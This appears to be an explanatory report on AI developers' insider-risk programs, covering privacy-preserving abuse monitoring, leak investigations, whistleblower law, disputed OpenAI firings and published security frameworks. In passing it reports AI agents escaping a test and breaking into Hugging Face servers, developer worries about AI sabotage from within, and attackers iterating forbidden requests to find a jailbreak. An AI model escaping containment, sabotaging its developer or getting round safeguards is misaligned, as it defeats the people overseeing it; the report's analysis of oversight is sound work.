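Anthropic says its employees get no access to raw conversations when it uses Clio for research or to analyze general usage. Clio is therefore a good alternative to having product managers browse chats to learn what users want. It can also reveal coordinated abuse. Anthropic has described how Clio found a network of accounts producing search-engine spam, although no single chat looked bad. But because Clio discards small groups of conversations, it can't find one person planning an attack, and stopping an abuser still requires tracing the abuse back to a particular account.

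### Catching abuse while reading less

A company may miss evidence of abuse when it decides not to read or store a chat. Suppose a service handles a billion chats a day and its software flags one in 10,000. Reviewers would have 100,000 chats to read each day, and at two minutes each the company would need about 420 reviewers working eight-hour days. If 1,000 of the flagged chats involved abuse, reviewers would also read 99,000 that didn't.

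The company could raise the threshold so that the software flags only 10,000 chats a day. That would take about 42 reviewers and spare 90,000 people from having a stranger read their chat. But if the higher threshold missed 30% of the real cases, 300 a day would get through. These numbers are invented. Better software can reduce both the number of chats read and the number of cases missed, but at any given level of accuracy, the company can reduce one only by increasing the other.

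Deleting chats quickly creates a similar problem, because some abuse is visible only across many requests. Anthropic gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one will work. Each may look harmless or fail by itself. On June 9, 2026, the company therefore began requiring 30-day storage of chats with its most capable models. The requirement applies even to business customers who previously had zero data retention, under which a provider keeps no chats after answering.

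Many customers objected to the 30-day retention rule. Banks, hospitals and law firms had trouble using the models, and Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of them, according to Willing (2026), *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Anthropic then announced a system that lets customers keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control. Its software looks for patterns of abuse there and sends any warning to the customer, whose staff can investigate, as Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains. The 30-day rule remains the default, but in November 2026 Anthropic was offering eligible customers zero retention until the new system was ready for them, according to its *Covered Models*.

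OpenAI had previewed a similar idea in August. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), its software can look for patterns across a customer's stored chats and send OpenAI only the type and severity of a problem. OpenAI's staff can't see the chats even after a warning, unless the customer chooses to share them. However, OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse for human review, because US law requires it to report such material. It also reserves the right to store and read flagged chats from specific customers when it needs to investigate a severe risk.

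Both designs would protect customers from curious employees at the AI company. They also work well against someone who steals a customer's password, since the customer wants to catch the thief. They are weaker when the customer is the abuser. If a company is using a model to plan cyberattacks, a warning sent only to that company accomplishes nothing. OpenAI's design handles this case better because OpenAI also receives a signal and can cut the customer off. But OpenAI may be unable to tell an attack from a security firm's authorized test using the signal alone.

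If the customer reviews chats instead of the AI company, the insider risk moves to the customer too. A bank's security team, for example, would be reading colleagues' chats, and a member of that team could snoop just as an AI company's reviewer could. The bank therefore needs the same tickets, logs and audits as the AI company.

Individual users have no security team to investigate a warning, so the AI company will have to keep reading some of their chats. It should be able to tell them when it has done so. To avoid warning real abusers, the company could delay the notice until an investigation ends, or for 90 days, and make exceptions where the law or someone's safety requires it. Some people would find the notice upsetting, but it would let them ask why someone read their conversation, as some business customers already can.

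## Leaks, whistleblowing and staff trust

Access logs used to detect employees snooping on users' chats can also show who opened an internal memo just before it appeared in the news. A company that searches these logs for a leaker may instead find someone who reported a danger to the authorities, and punishing that person may be illegal. Staff who expect such searches may also stop reporting dangers.

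### Four acts that look alike in a log

Suppose four employees open the same memo about a failed safety test and photograph it with their own phones. One sends the photo to a reporter, one to the state's attorney general and one to a friend at a rival company. The fourth bets online that the company will delay its next model. The logs show only that four people read a document they had permission to open, so an investigator has to find out where the information went and why.

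AI companies have had public cases resembling each of these acts. On September 1, 2026, The Information published an article about the technique behind OpenAI's Astra model and the security concerns it had caused. OpenAI hasn't publicly named the source.

Reports to regulators are usually confidential, so the best public example of a warning to an authority is from a former employee. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, quit Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could become too powerful for humans to control. He was due to testify to the New York City Council on October 5 at its speaker's request, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). US lawmakers had already called for new rules after an Anthropic researcher, apparently Coxon, went public (BNN Bloomberg, *‘AI could kill all humans’*, 2026).

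The closest example of a tip to a rival is xAI's unproven claim that Xuechen Li copied its files before joining OpenAI. Unlike copying files, passing on a tip in conversation leaves no record, and such cases seldom reach court.

OpenAI fired an employee who had used confidential information for personal profit on prediction markets, websites where people bet on future events. Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's head of applications, told staff about the firing in an internal message, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. OpenAI didn't reveal the employee's name or the bets. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* notes that these markets have courted people with inside information, so a company can't rely on them to turn its staff away.

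### OpenAI's dismissals in 2024 and 2026

In spring 2024, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner for allegedly leaking information. He had previously warned its board about foreign theft. In a podcast interview that June, Aschenbrenner said the leak was a brainstorming document about safety that he had shared with three outside researchers for feedback, after removing what he thought was sensitive.

A similar dispute followed in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026).

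Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate how OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI developers. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident. He wrote that "talking to METR was my job," but said OpenAI told him, in person and not in writing, that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

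Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to OpenAI's oversight bodies, says she had permission to use the account for recruiting and later asked the IT department to remove her access, which it failed to do. It also says she told the executive within minutes of accidentally opening a sensitive message. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning readable by humans. The letter says he checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing material. All three deny being the source for The Information's article.

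OpenAI replied that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct by the three researchers but gave no specifics.

Outsiders can't tell who is right, but some claims are easy to check. Wang's requests, for example, should appear in IT records. Korbak's case may depend on what the rules said at the time. The letter says OpenAI was still writing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation, while OpenAI says they were clear. Dated copies of the policies would settle much of the disagreement.

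*年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, cites unnamed foreign media as reporting that OpenAI's security team opened the three researchers' personal phones during a leak investigation and found that they had exchanged disappearing messages with an outside safety researcher. The article doesn't say whether the researchers had agreed to the search. This secondhand account is weak evidence that the search happened, and the messages are weak evidence of a leak, since many people use disappearing messages for privacy. An innocent person also can't use deleted messages to clear themselves.

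### What the law forbids an investigator to do

A protected disclosure is a report of wrongdoing or danger for which the law forbids retaliation. Four legal protections matter most to a program in California.

| Law | Whom it protects | What they may disclose | What an investigator may not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53, to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or certain colleagues | Punish the report, or enforce a rule or contract that prevents it |
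| Federal trade-secret immunity | Employees, contractors and consultants | Trade secrets, in confidence, to an official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law | Use trade-secret law against them for the report |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 21F-17(a) | Anyone | Possible securities violations, to SEC staff | Impede the report, for example by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement |
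| National Labor Relations Act | Most private-sector employees, but not supervisors or independent contractors | Pay and working conditions, to one another and often to outsiders | Punish these discussions or spy on them |

SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers employees' reports of dangers that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the danger is specific and substantial. The law also requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. An employee in a covered role who sees the company skip a test it promised to run can therefore report a violation of law, even if the test was originally voluntary.

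The law also makes retaliation easier to prove. Suppose a researcher reports a danger to the attorney general in March, and the company fires the researcher in May for sending work files to a personal account. The researcher has to show that the report probably contributed to the firing. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have fired the researcher anyway. If ten colleagues sent themselves similar files and got only a warning, the company will probably lose.

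SB 53's whistleblower protections have large gaps. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) credits the law with giving employees a secure way to report and reminding them of their rights. But late amendments narrowed the group it protects, as *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) explains. An engineer who maintains computing clusters and notices that model weights are exposed may fall outside that group. An older California law would still protect the engineer for reporting a suspected legal violation. SB 53 itself doesn't protect disclosures to the press or to an outside evaluator such as METR.

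Because of trade-secret immunity, an investigator can't assume that an employee is a thief when data-loss prevention software flags 40 files sent to a law firm. The employee may be seeking advice about reporting a crime. But the immunity statute, which GovInfo's *Economic espionage* reproduces, doesn't excuse "the unlawful access of material by unauthorized means", so the investigator can still ask how the employee got the files. A company has to mention the immunity in its confidentiality agreements or in a policy they refer to. If it doesn't, it can't recover extra damages or legal fees in a federal trade-secret suit against an employee who never got the notice.

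The SEC's rule also applies when employees leave. Its text, in CustomsMobile's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, forbids "any action to impede" people from contacting the commission's staff. In January 2024, the SEC fined J.P. Morgan $18 million over confidentiality agreements with clients. It also charged the investment firm Two Sigma over its separation agreements, even though those agreements didn't stop departing employees from complaining later, according to the National Law Review. An exit interviewer therefore shouldn't ask an engineer to sign a statement that they have never complained to a regulator.

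Labor law protects ordinary complaints that a security team might mistake for disloyalty. Employees may discuss whether their pay is fair, whether monitoring is excessive or why a colleague lost their job. Investigators may not search chat channels to find out who is organizing such discussions. The law offers less protection to someone warning that a model could help make a weapon, because that is a danger to the public and not obviously a working condition.

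A search for a leaker can turn up a protected disclosure. An investigator who finds a draft complaint to the attorney general should stop reading and pass it to a lawyer who isn't working on the case. Once investigators have read it, the company will find it harder to show that the complaint didn't influence what they did next.

### The 2024 exit agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter

In 2024, departing OpenAI employees risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. The agreement also forbade them from mentioning that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). After the press reported on the agreements, OpenAI backed down and released most former employees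 from the promise.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them didn't involve illegal acts. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risk, create an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards, regulators and independent experts, and support open criticism. The most contested request was that companies not retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

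SB 53 has since written part of this into law. Large developers must give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the person who made a report every month, and share reports each quarter with officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. The law doesn't require a channel to independent experts, and it doesn't protect anyone for going to the press. Leaving out the press is defensible, because an employee who misjudges a risk can't take back published details of a dangerous capability. But it leaves employees with no protected next step if the company and the government both ignore their report.

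Even a worker with a good case may struggle to prove retaliation. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost no one could prove that such a firing was retaliation. SB 53 might not help, because harm to children from a chatbot may not meet the law's definition of a catastrophe. In August 2026, the three were still urging Congress to strengthen its proposals for a federal law.

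### Whether monitoring silences staff

Korbak and colleagues argue that sudden firings under unclear rules frighten the people best placed to notice a danger. If conduct that was normal last month can now get someone fired, they write, everyone has to guess what is allowed. Wang said the message to remaining staff was that they could be fired next for raising concerns or working closely with outside safety groups.

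This fear could matter even if its effect on each person is moderate. Suppose five people notice a dangerous flaw and each independently has a 30% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. If fear halves each person's chance to 15%, the chance of at least one report falls to 56%. If the company has also restricted access so that only two people can see the flaw, it falls to 28%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a company that restricts access needs to work harder to make reporting safe.

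Weak security endangers the purpose many employees joined for, since a foreign state could steal a model and run it without its safeguards. Some OpenAI staff have complained that the company monitored too little, so people who worry about safety often support security too. OpenAI can also reasonably argue that it can't share sensitive findings with staff it doesn't trust to follow its rules.

Both arguments can be right because they mostly concern different kinds of monitoring. An alert for copying model weights will rarely frighten employees with safety concerns, who have no need to copy them. Searching everyone's messages for whoever spoke to a reporter is much more likely to frighten these employees, since they may be discussing the same subject. It also protects less, because the information is already public. A company should therefore put more effort into preventing large thefts than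 into finding the sources of news articles.

Studies of workplace monitoring find small average effects. A 2023 meta-analysis by Ravid and colleagues in *Personnel Psychology* combined 94 samples covering more than 23,000 workers. Electronic monitoring had almost no correlation with performance (r = −0.01) and a small one with stress (r = 0.11). If an employer monitored half its staff, a correlation of 0.11 would mean that roughly 55% of monitored workers had above-average stress, compared with 45% of unmonitored workers. A 2022 meta-analysis of 70 samples by Siegel, König and Lazar found that monitored workers had slightly lower job satisfaction (r = −0.10) and engaged in slightly more harmful behavior at work, such as rule-breaking (r = 0.09).

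Monitoring can still reduce theft. Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2015) studied 392 restaurants that introduced software to flag suspicious transactions. The restaurants adopted it at different times, so the researchers could compare those that had it with those that didn't have it yet. Theft fell by about a fifth, and revenue rose by about 7%.

None of these studies measured whether employees became less willing to report a danger, and restaurant servers face very different choices from AI researchers. Many of the samples also concerned software that tracks productivity, which workers may resent more than a log of who opened a file. Even a small average effect matters if the few people silenced by monitoring are the ones who know about a serious problem. Ravid and colleagues offer a more useful result for a program, finding that workers had better attitudes where monitoring was more transparent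 and less invasive.

### Safeguards for critics and investigators

A company can start by publishing its monitoring rules to all staff. The rules should cover which activity the company logs, who can search messages, what justifies a search and whether it will ask to see personal phones. The company can keep its alert thresholds secret. Thieves will learn something from the rules, but most already assume that the company logs downloads, and honest employees will no longer have to guess what it monitors.

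Staff who work with outside evaluators need more specific rules. Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with these evaluators. A useful rule would list what employees can share freely and name someone who can approve anything else within a day. Such rules will matter more if OpenAI keeps its chief executive's September 2026 promise to give independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, since those evaluators would then be insiders too.

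Employees also need a reporting channel that the security team doesn't run, such as an office that answers to a committee of the board. Someone who wants to complain about the security team, or who fears that it will investigate them, won't use a channel it controls. The office should keep its records on a system that investigators can't search. The company should also forbid anyone from using access logs to identify the author of an anonymous report. If only 12 people know about a project, the author of a report about it is probably one of them, and access logs could help identify which one.

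Before the security team opens a case on someone who has criticized the company or reported a concern, a lawyer outside that person's chain of command should review the evidence. The lawyer can ask whether the team would open the same case on an employee who had never complained. The security team can preserve the logs and suspend the person's access to model weights during the review, so that a thief can't gain time by filing a complaint. The review should take a day at most. A critic who copies weights to a personal drive should face the same investigation as anyone else.

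The company should also limit how it uses monitoring data. If it collects records to detect theft, managers shouldn't use them in performance reviews or to find out who supports a petition. The company should log investigators' searches and have outsiders audit them, just as it should for searches of users' chats.

These limits also apply to executives. A security recruiter quoted by Huxiu says security teams have no veto and executives do what they want. Staff will notice if the company fires a researcher for telling an evaluator something that an executive later tells a reporter.

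An annual count of cases can show whether the safeguards work. Suppose 5% of a company's staff have formally raised a concern, but they are the subjects of 30% of its investigations. The board would have good reason to read those case files, although the disparity would not prove retaliation, since safety researchers may handle more sensitive material than most of their colleagues.

Before dismissing an employee after an investigation, the company should give them the reason in writing and a chance to answer it. Korbak and colleagues say OpenAI never asked them about a board-level memo that later featured in rumors about their firing. A company may have good reasons not to publish its evidence, including the privacy of the people it fires. It can instead let someone independent, such as a retired judge, examine the evidence and tell staff whether it supports the decision.

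## What AI developers have disclosed about their programs

Outsiders can't inspect an AI developer's insider-risk program, so most of what they know about it comes from the company. The main source is its frontier safety framework, a published policy on dangerous capabilities and the safeguards they trigger, including security measures. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they protect unreleased model weights from people inside and outside the company, and to follow what they publish. Developers also reveal parts of their programs in stock-market filings, statements to reporters, lawsuits and job advertisements, but these mostly don't commit them to anything.

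Frameworks change often. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, so a developer's promise means little without a date.

### Anthropic's current policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic's main plan for insiders is to reach a state it calls "eyes on everything", in which it would keep central logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behavior by human and AI insiders.

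In its roadmap, Anthropic set January 1, 2027 as the target for moving toward this state. It treats roadmap goals as public targets, not hard commitments. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company's offline monitoring, which checks activity after the fact, didn't yet cover all employees or all use of sensitive computing clusters.

Anthropic's recommendation for the industry is more demanding. Once AI can automate AI research, it wants developers to make a strong argument that their models won't significantly help even malicious employees with the highest level of access cause a catastrophe. It expects this to require an internal usage policy that nobody, including the chief executive, can easily get around. That is hard to achieve because a security team usually answers to the chief executive.

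But Anthropic hasn't promised to meet it alone. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the February 2026 rewrite, points out that the old policy presented some of these industry-wide recommendations as Anthropic's own commitments. Anthropic says it made the change because a company that paused by itself would leave the field to developers with weaker protections. That argument is reasonable for pausing but weaker for insider risk, because logging what the chief executive does with an unfiltered model would hardly slow Anthropic in its race with OpenAI.

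Anthropic has disclosed some details of its program only in passing. It seems to have its own clearance levels, because it promises to share lightly redacted risk reports with "regular-clearance" staff and the full text with at least 200 employees. That minimum is under 4% of the 5,300 employees it had in September. In October 2024, Anthropic listed clearance levels among its non-binding plans, along with a structured insider-threat program, decoys that look like model weights, sweeps for hidden microphones and test attacks that imitate an insider (Anthropic, 2026).

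The policy also lets staff report violations anonymously, and at least one of the executives who can receive a report doesn't answer to the officer in charge of the policy. The board gets a summary every quarter. The main text of the policy doesn't describe how Anthropic vets applicants or what it does when someone leaves.

The company has said very little publicly about vetting. According to Constantin, it told the Financial Times in November 2026 that it had strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. That description is so general that a company with a basic background check and a few access logs could give it too. The newspaper also reported that Anthropic had recruited from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve monitoring its staff.

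Anthropic filed its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on November 2, before its shares began trading. According to Constantin, the filing warns investors about fake applicants and about pressure on staff from states or competitors. Companies can face lawsuits if they hide a serious risk from investors, so these warnings deserve some weight. But the same fear of lawsuits encourages companies to list every danger they can think of, and a warning about a danger doesn't explain how the company defends against it.

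### The insiders Anthropic excluded in May 2025

AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, is a set of safeguards that Anthropic designed for models that could significantly help someone with basic scientific training make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Its security safeguards are meant to protect model weights from most attackers. On May 14, 2025, eight days before releasing its first model under ASL-3, Anthropic changed a footnote about which insiders count among those attackers.

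ASL-3 had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Under the new footnote, it excludes all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" insiders, which Anthropic defined as anyone who has standing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. Skill is not part of the definition, so a skilled hacker in the accounts department without such access is a "basic" insider, whom the standard still covers.

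Because the definition includes people who can request access, two-party authorization doesn't shrink the excluded group. If a company gives nobody standing access but lets 500 engineers request it, all 500 fall outside the standard.

Anthropic explained its reasoning for each of the two dangers that could trigger ASL-3. For weapons, it was mainly worried about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that reliably defeats the safeguards, was more likely to cause this than theft. It added that few employees could steal a model, so employees added little to the overall risk. For models that can do the work of a junior AI researcher, it was mainly worried about the AI sabotaging the company from within, which doesn't require anyone to steal weights.

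Critics replied that a thief might take a model for commercial reasons and that copies could then spread widely. Anthropic can't recall stolen weights the way it can patch a jailbreak. The argument about AI research is weaker still, since a rival or hostile state could steal a model able to do such research and use it to speed up its own research. ASL-3 was also supposed to be enough until models reached the next threshold, by which point they would be much more capable than the ones Anthropic had in mind.

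Critics also asked how a company that can't stop an engineer from stealing the weights could stop a criminal who has that engineer's password. ASL-3 still covers attacks by organized criminals, and criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account. Two-party authorization partly addresses this, since a criminal with one stolen account still has to fool the approver.

The timing made people suspicious, because a company that relaxes a standard a week before it takes effect may have been about to miss it. There are innocent explanations, such as temporary measures that met the old standard but were too burdensome to keep, and nobody has shown that Anthropic broke its own rules. Anthropic called the change a "minor revision". Whether that is fair depends on how many employees the change excluded. The footnote didn't give a number or explain exactly which systems "process model weights",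 so it could be 20 people or most of the technical staff.

The exclusion still matters because Anthropic commits in its current policy to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. The company thinks AI could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. At that point, its own recommendation would cover every insider it excluded in 2025, including the most privileged, so it may have only months to build defenses it once considered unnecessary.

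ASL-3 also barely addresses secrets other than weights. Anthropic says its wider security program covers other intellectual property and customer data. But Huxiu reports that Cathedral, a security company taking part in Anthropic's bug-finding program, attacked the outside software that Anthropic uses for HR, customer records and IT. Within 12 hours, its AI agent reached meeting notes, salaries and Slack messages about Anthropic's most advanced models. Anthropic said the attack involved only a limited set of systems and no weights or code. An ordinary employee might have been able to find the same material.

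In the May 2025 report, Anthropic said that 5.2% of its employees worked in security or related jobs, just above the 5% minimum it had expected to need. With 5,300 employees, it would need about 276 such people to maintain that share. Anthropic also required partners that host its models to have insider-threat protections "equivalent" to its own, which implies that it has some, but it didn't say what they were.

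### OpenAI

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, and requires stronger security once a model reaches High. OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology that July, when it released ChatGPT agent. In the system card, the safety document that accompanies a release, OpenAI said it protected model weights with access controls, limits on outbound data and monitoring. It also mentioned an insider-risk program but did not describe how the program worked.

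OpenAI has been more specific on its security pages, which describe the access-request tool and the rule that several people must approve access to unreleased weights. It disclosed more after the alleged bugging and the Reuters investigation, saying that it had restricted a suspect's access before his arrest and that it kept much of its most sensitive work outside the main code repository. These later statements are useful, but OpenAI chose them to answer particular accusations, so they don't describe the whole program.

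OpenAI's appointments suggest that it is worried about espionage. In August 2025 it hired Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, to run corporate security worldwide, and Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, sits on its board, as Constantin notes. Asked about espionage in November 2026, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it treats protecting its technology, data and people as "a matter of national importance".

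### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's security levels. In the September 2025 version, the company recommends roughly SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that substantially speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could fully automate it.

Protection against insiders begins at SL3 on RAND's scale. A model that could help make a biological weapon would therefore need protection from opportunistic hackers, but not necessarily from a disgruntled senior researcher. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have similar policies, which call for the strictest protection against insiders only when AI speeds up AI research. Google may do more in practice than its framework recommends, since it already had data-loss prevention software when Ding was copying files.

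Meta's February 2025 Frontier AI Framework applies least privilege to whole models by limiting how many people can access the riskier ones. If Meta judges a model's risk to be high, only a core research team may use it. If the risk is critical, Meta stops development and restricts access to a small number of experts. How well this works depends on the size of the "core research team", which could be a dozen people or several hundred at a company like Meta.

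xAI said in its August 2025 risk management framework that its security was good enough to stop a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical information about its models. Read literally, that includes an employee acting alone. Yet in the same month, xAI sued Xuechen Li over files he had allegedly copied. The lawsuit is more informative than the promise, because xAI had to reveal how it monitors laptops and how long it took to notice the copying.

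### Job advertisements

In July 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three other companies voluntarily promised the White House that they would invest in safeguards against insider threats to unreleased weights. In early 2024, OpenAI advertised for an insider-risk investigator "as a part of our commitment to the White House". Companies have a reason to describe the work accurately in job ads, because they want to attract people who can do it.

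That investigator would have had to do nearly everything, from defining warning signs and investigating suspicious activity to training staff and overseeing data-loss prevention. OpenAI wanted three years' experience. Its later, undated ad, *Insider Risk Detection Engineer*, raised this to five and added searches of public sources, which could reveal an undeclared outside company like Ding's.

By 2026 OpenAI had split the work into more specialized jobs. It wanted a detection engineer to automate investigations and deal with new risks in AI infrastructure, for $266,000 to $385,000 a year plus shares. The duties no longer included staff training. The engineer had to balance preventive controls against "user friction", which suggests OpenAI knew researchers would resist controls that slowed them down.

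Huxiu describes a second 2026 opening, for a senior global security investigator with at least eight years' experience and a US government security clearance. The investigator would run investigations lasting months, interview people, check suppliers and work with the police when necessary.

| | Insider-risk investigator, 2024 | Senior global security investigator, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | 3 years | 8 years |
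| Clearance | Not listed | US government clearance |
| Base pay | $140,000 to $275,000 | $230,400 to $500,000 |
| Scope | Staff activity, training, data-loss prevention | Staff, outside attackers and suppliers |

The pay figures come from Huxiu. The clearance requirement suggests that OpenAI now expects to face intelligence services, since a dispute over copied files rarely requires a clearance. The requirement also limits the job largely to people who have worked for the government or its contractors.

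According to Huxiu, Anthropic has advertised for an internal-risk investigator who would look first at "our people" and then at data and infrastructure. The investigator would handle alerts, conduct sensitive interviews, use Claude to speed up cases and work out whether outsiders are targeting an employee.

A job ad can't show whether the company filled the job or whether the new hire got the access and authority to do it. Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent who now runs a security firm, told Reuters that demand for experienced people exceeds supply, so some of these jobs may have stayed open for long.

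### Counting counterintelligence hires

Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, has counted how many people AI companies hired for counterintelligence, the work of detecting and stopping spies. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports the figures, which Reuters compiled. A dash means the article gives no figure.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to mid-November |
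|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 14 | 33 |
| OpenAI | — | 9 | 22 |
| Nvidia | — | — | 16 |

Anthropic's count of counterintelligence hires more than doubled in 2026, but the company also more than doubled in size. Its headcount rose by about 1,360 in 2025 and by about 3,000 in the first nine months of 2026. The counterintelligence hires equal about 1.0% of the increase in 2025 and 1.1% in 2026. Counterintelligence hiring seems to have kept pace with the company's growth, with little sign that Anthropic gave it a larger share of total hiring.

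The counts also mix different kinds of work. Huxiu describes these figures as hiring to catch insiders, but counterintelligence can include people who study foreign hacking groups and never investigate a colleague. Anthropic's ad for a threat-intelligence engineer, for example, describes a job focused almost entirely on outside attackers. A count based on job titles could also miss HR specialists or software engineers who work full time on insider risk, as well as former spies who don't name their employer online.

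The number of people hired is not the number on staff, because some leave. It also doesn't measure results. A company with three good investigators and complete logs may catch more than a company with 30 investigators that deletes its logs after a month.

Nvidia's 16 hires did not prevent a security scandal involving its chief executive. In November 2026, Jensen Huang resigned for less than two weeks after reports about a relationship with someone US officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. Huang disputes that, and Nvidia's board doesn't think the relationship compromised company secrets. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, told Fortune that companies need a way for others to step in when the boss won't listen. Hiring more investigators doesn't create one if they all report to the boss.

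### How much should stay secret

Developers have a good reason to withhold some details. If a company announced that it deletes access logs after 90 days, a thief would copy files and wait 90 days before using them. If it named the computing clusters that its monitoring doesn't cover, an intelligence service would know which engineers to recruit.

This argument justifies less secrecy than companies tend to claim. A malicious insider already knows many of the controls from working with them every day, so secrecy mostly hinders outsiders. An attacker would also gain little from learning how many people can request access to the weights, how many investigations the company opened last year, or how long a typical alert waited for a reply. The public would learn a great deal from those figures about whether the program works.

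Disclosure also attracts criticism, which gives companies a bad reason for secrecy. People could object to Anthropic's May 2025 change because the company had published the old footnote, the new one and its reasons. A developer that never said which insiders it could stop would have had no published claim to retract. If only the more open companies get criticized, all of them will learn to write vaguer documents.

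Developers can confidentially show outside reviewers material that they withhold from the public. Anthropic showed the outside evaluator METR the passages redacted from its *2025 pilot risk report* and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. Under its current policy, Anthropic must give an outside reviewer a nearly complete text if a report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits information that matters to judging the risk. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publish their disagreements.

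The arrangement is promising, but Anthropic chooses the reviewers, with the approval of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which also elects most of the company's board. Anthropic looks for experts in testing models for dangerous capabilities. Someone who is excellent at judging whether a model could help make a weapon may not know whether a team of investigators is too small.

A regulator could bring in people with the right background and compare one developer with another. In May 2025, it could have asked Anthropic how many employees the new footnote excluded, and Anthropic could have answered without revealing the number to foreign spies. Parts of such a system exist. SB 53 lets developers redact their frameworks to protect trade secrets or security, but they have to explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years. Large developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services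 regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, and the public can't obtain these summaries through records requests. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to give its AI Office their full frameworks.

The strongest objection is that a regulator's files would put every developer's weaknesses in one place, so a spy who got into the agency would learn more than one who got into any single company. Inspectors could reduce this risk by reading the most sensitive records at the developer's office and taking away only their conclusions. An agency might also have too few experts to notice a bad answer, or be too friendly with the companies to complain about one. Publishing a few totals each year would guard against both problems, because outsiders could then ask why, for example, one developer gave ten times as many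 people access to its weights as another did.

For insider controls, confidential reporting combined with public totals seems better than either full disclosure or the current mix of slogans and redactions. It would take some staff time and cause the developer some embarrassment, but it would reveal very little that thieves could use.

### What each developer has stated

The table includes plans and targets as well as controls already in use. Each entry describes what the company had said by the date shown and may now be out of date.

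| Developer | Stated control | Source | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Invest in safeguards against insider threats to unreleased weights | White House commitments | July 2023 |
| Anthropic | A second person approves each request for access to weights, and access expires | Anthropic, ASL-3 report | May 2025 |
| Anthropic | ASL-3 covers only insiders who can't get access to systems that process weights | Anthropic, policy version 2.2 | May 2025 |
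| Anthropic | AI searches central logs for worrying behavior by people and AI systems (target: January 2027) | Anthropic, roadmap | October 2026 |
| Anthropic | Personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring | Statement relayed by Constantin | November 2026 |
| OpenAI | Access controls, outbound limits, monitoring and an insider-risk program | ChatGPT agent system card | July 2025 |
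| OpenAI | Automated detection and investigation of insider threats (duties of an advertised job) | OpenAI, job ad | 2026 |
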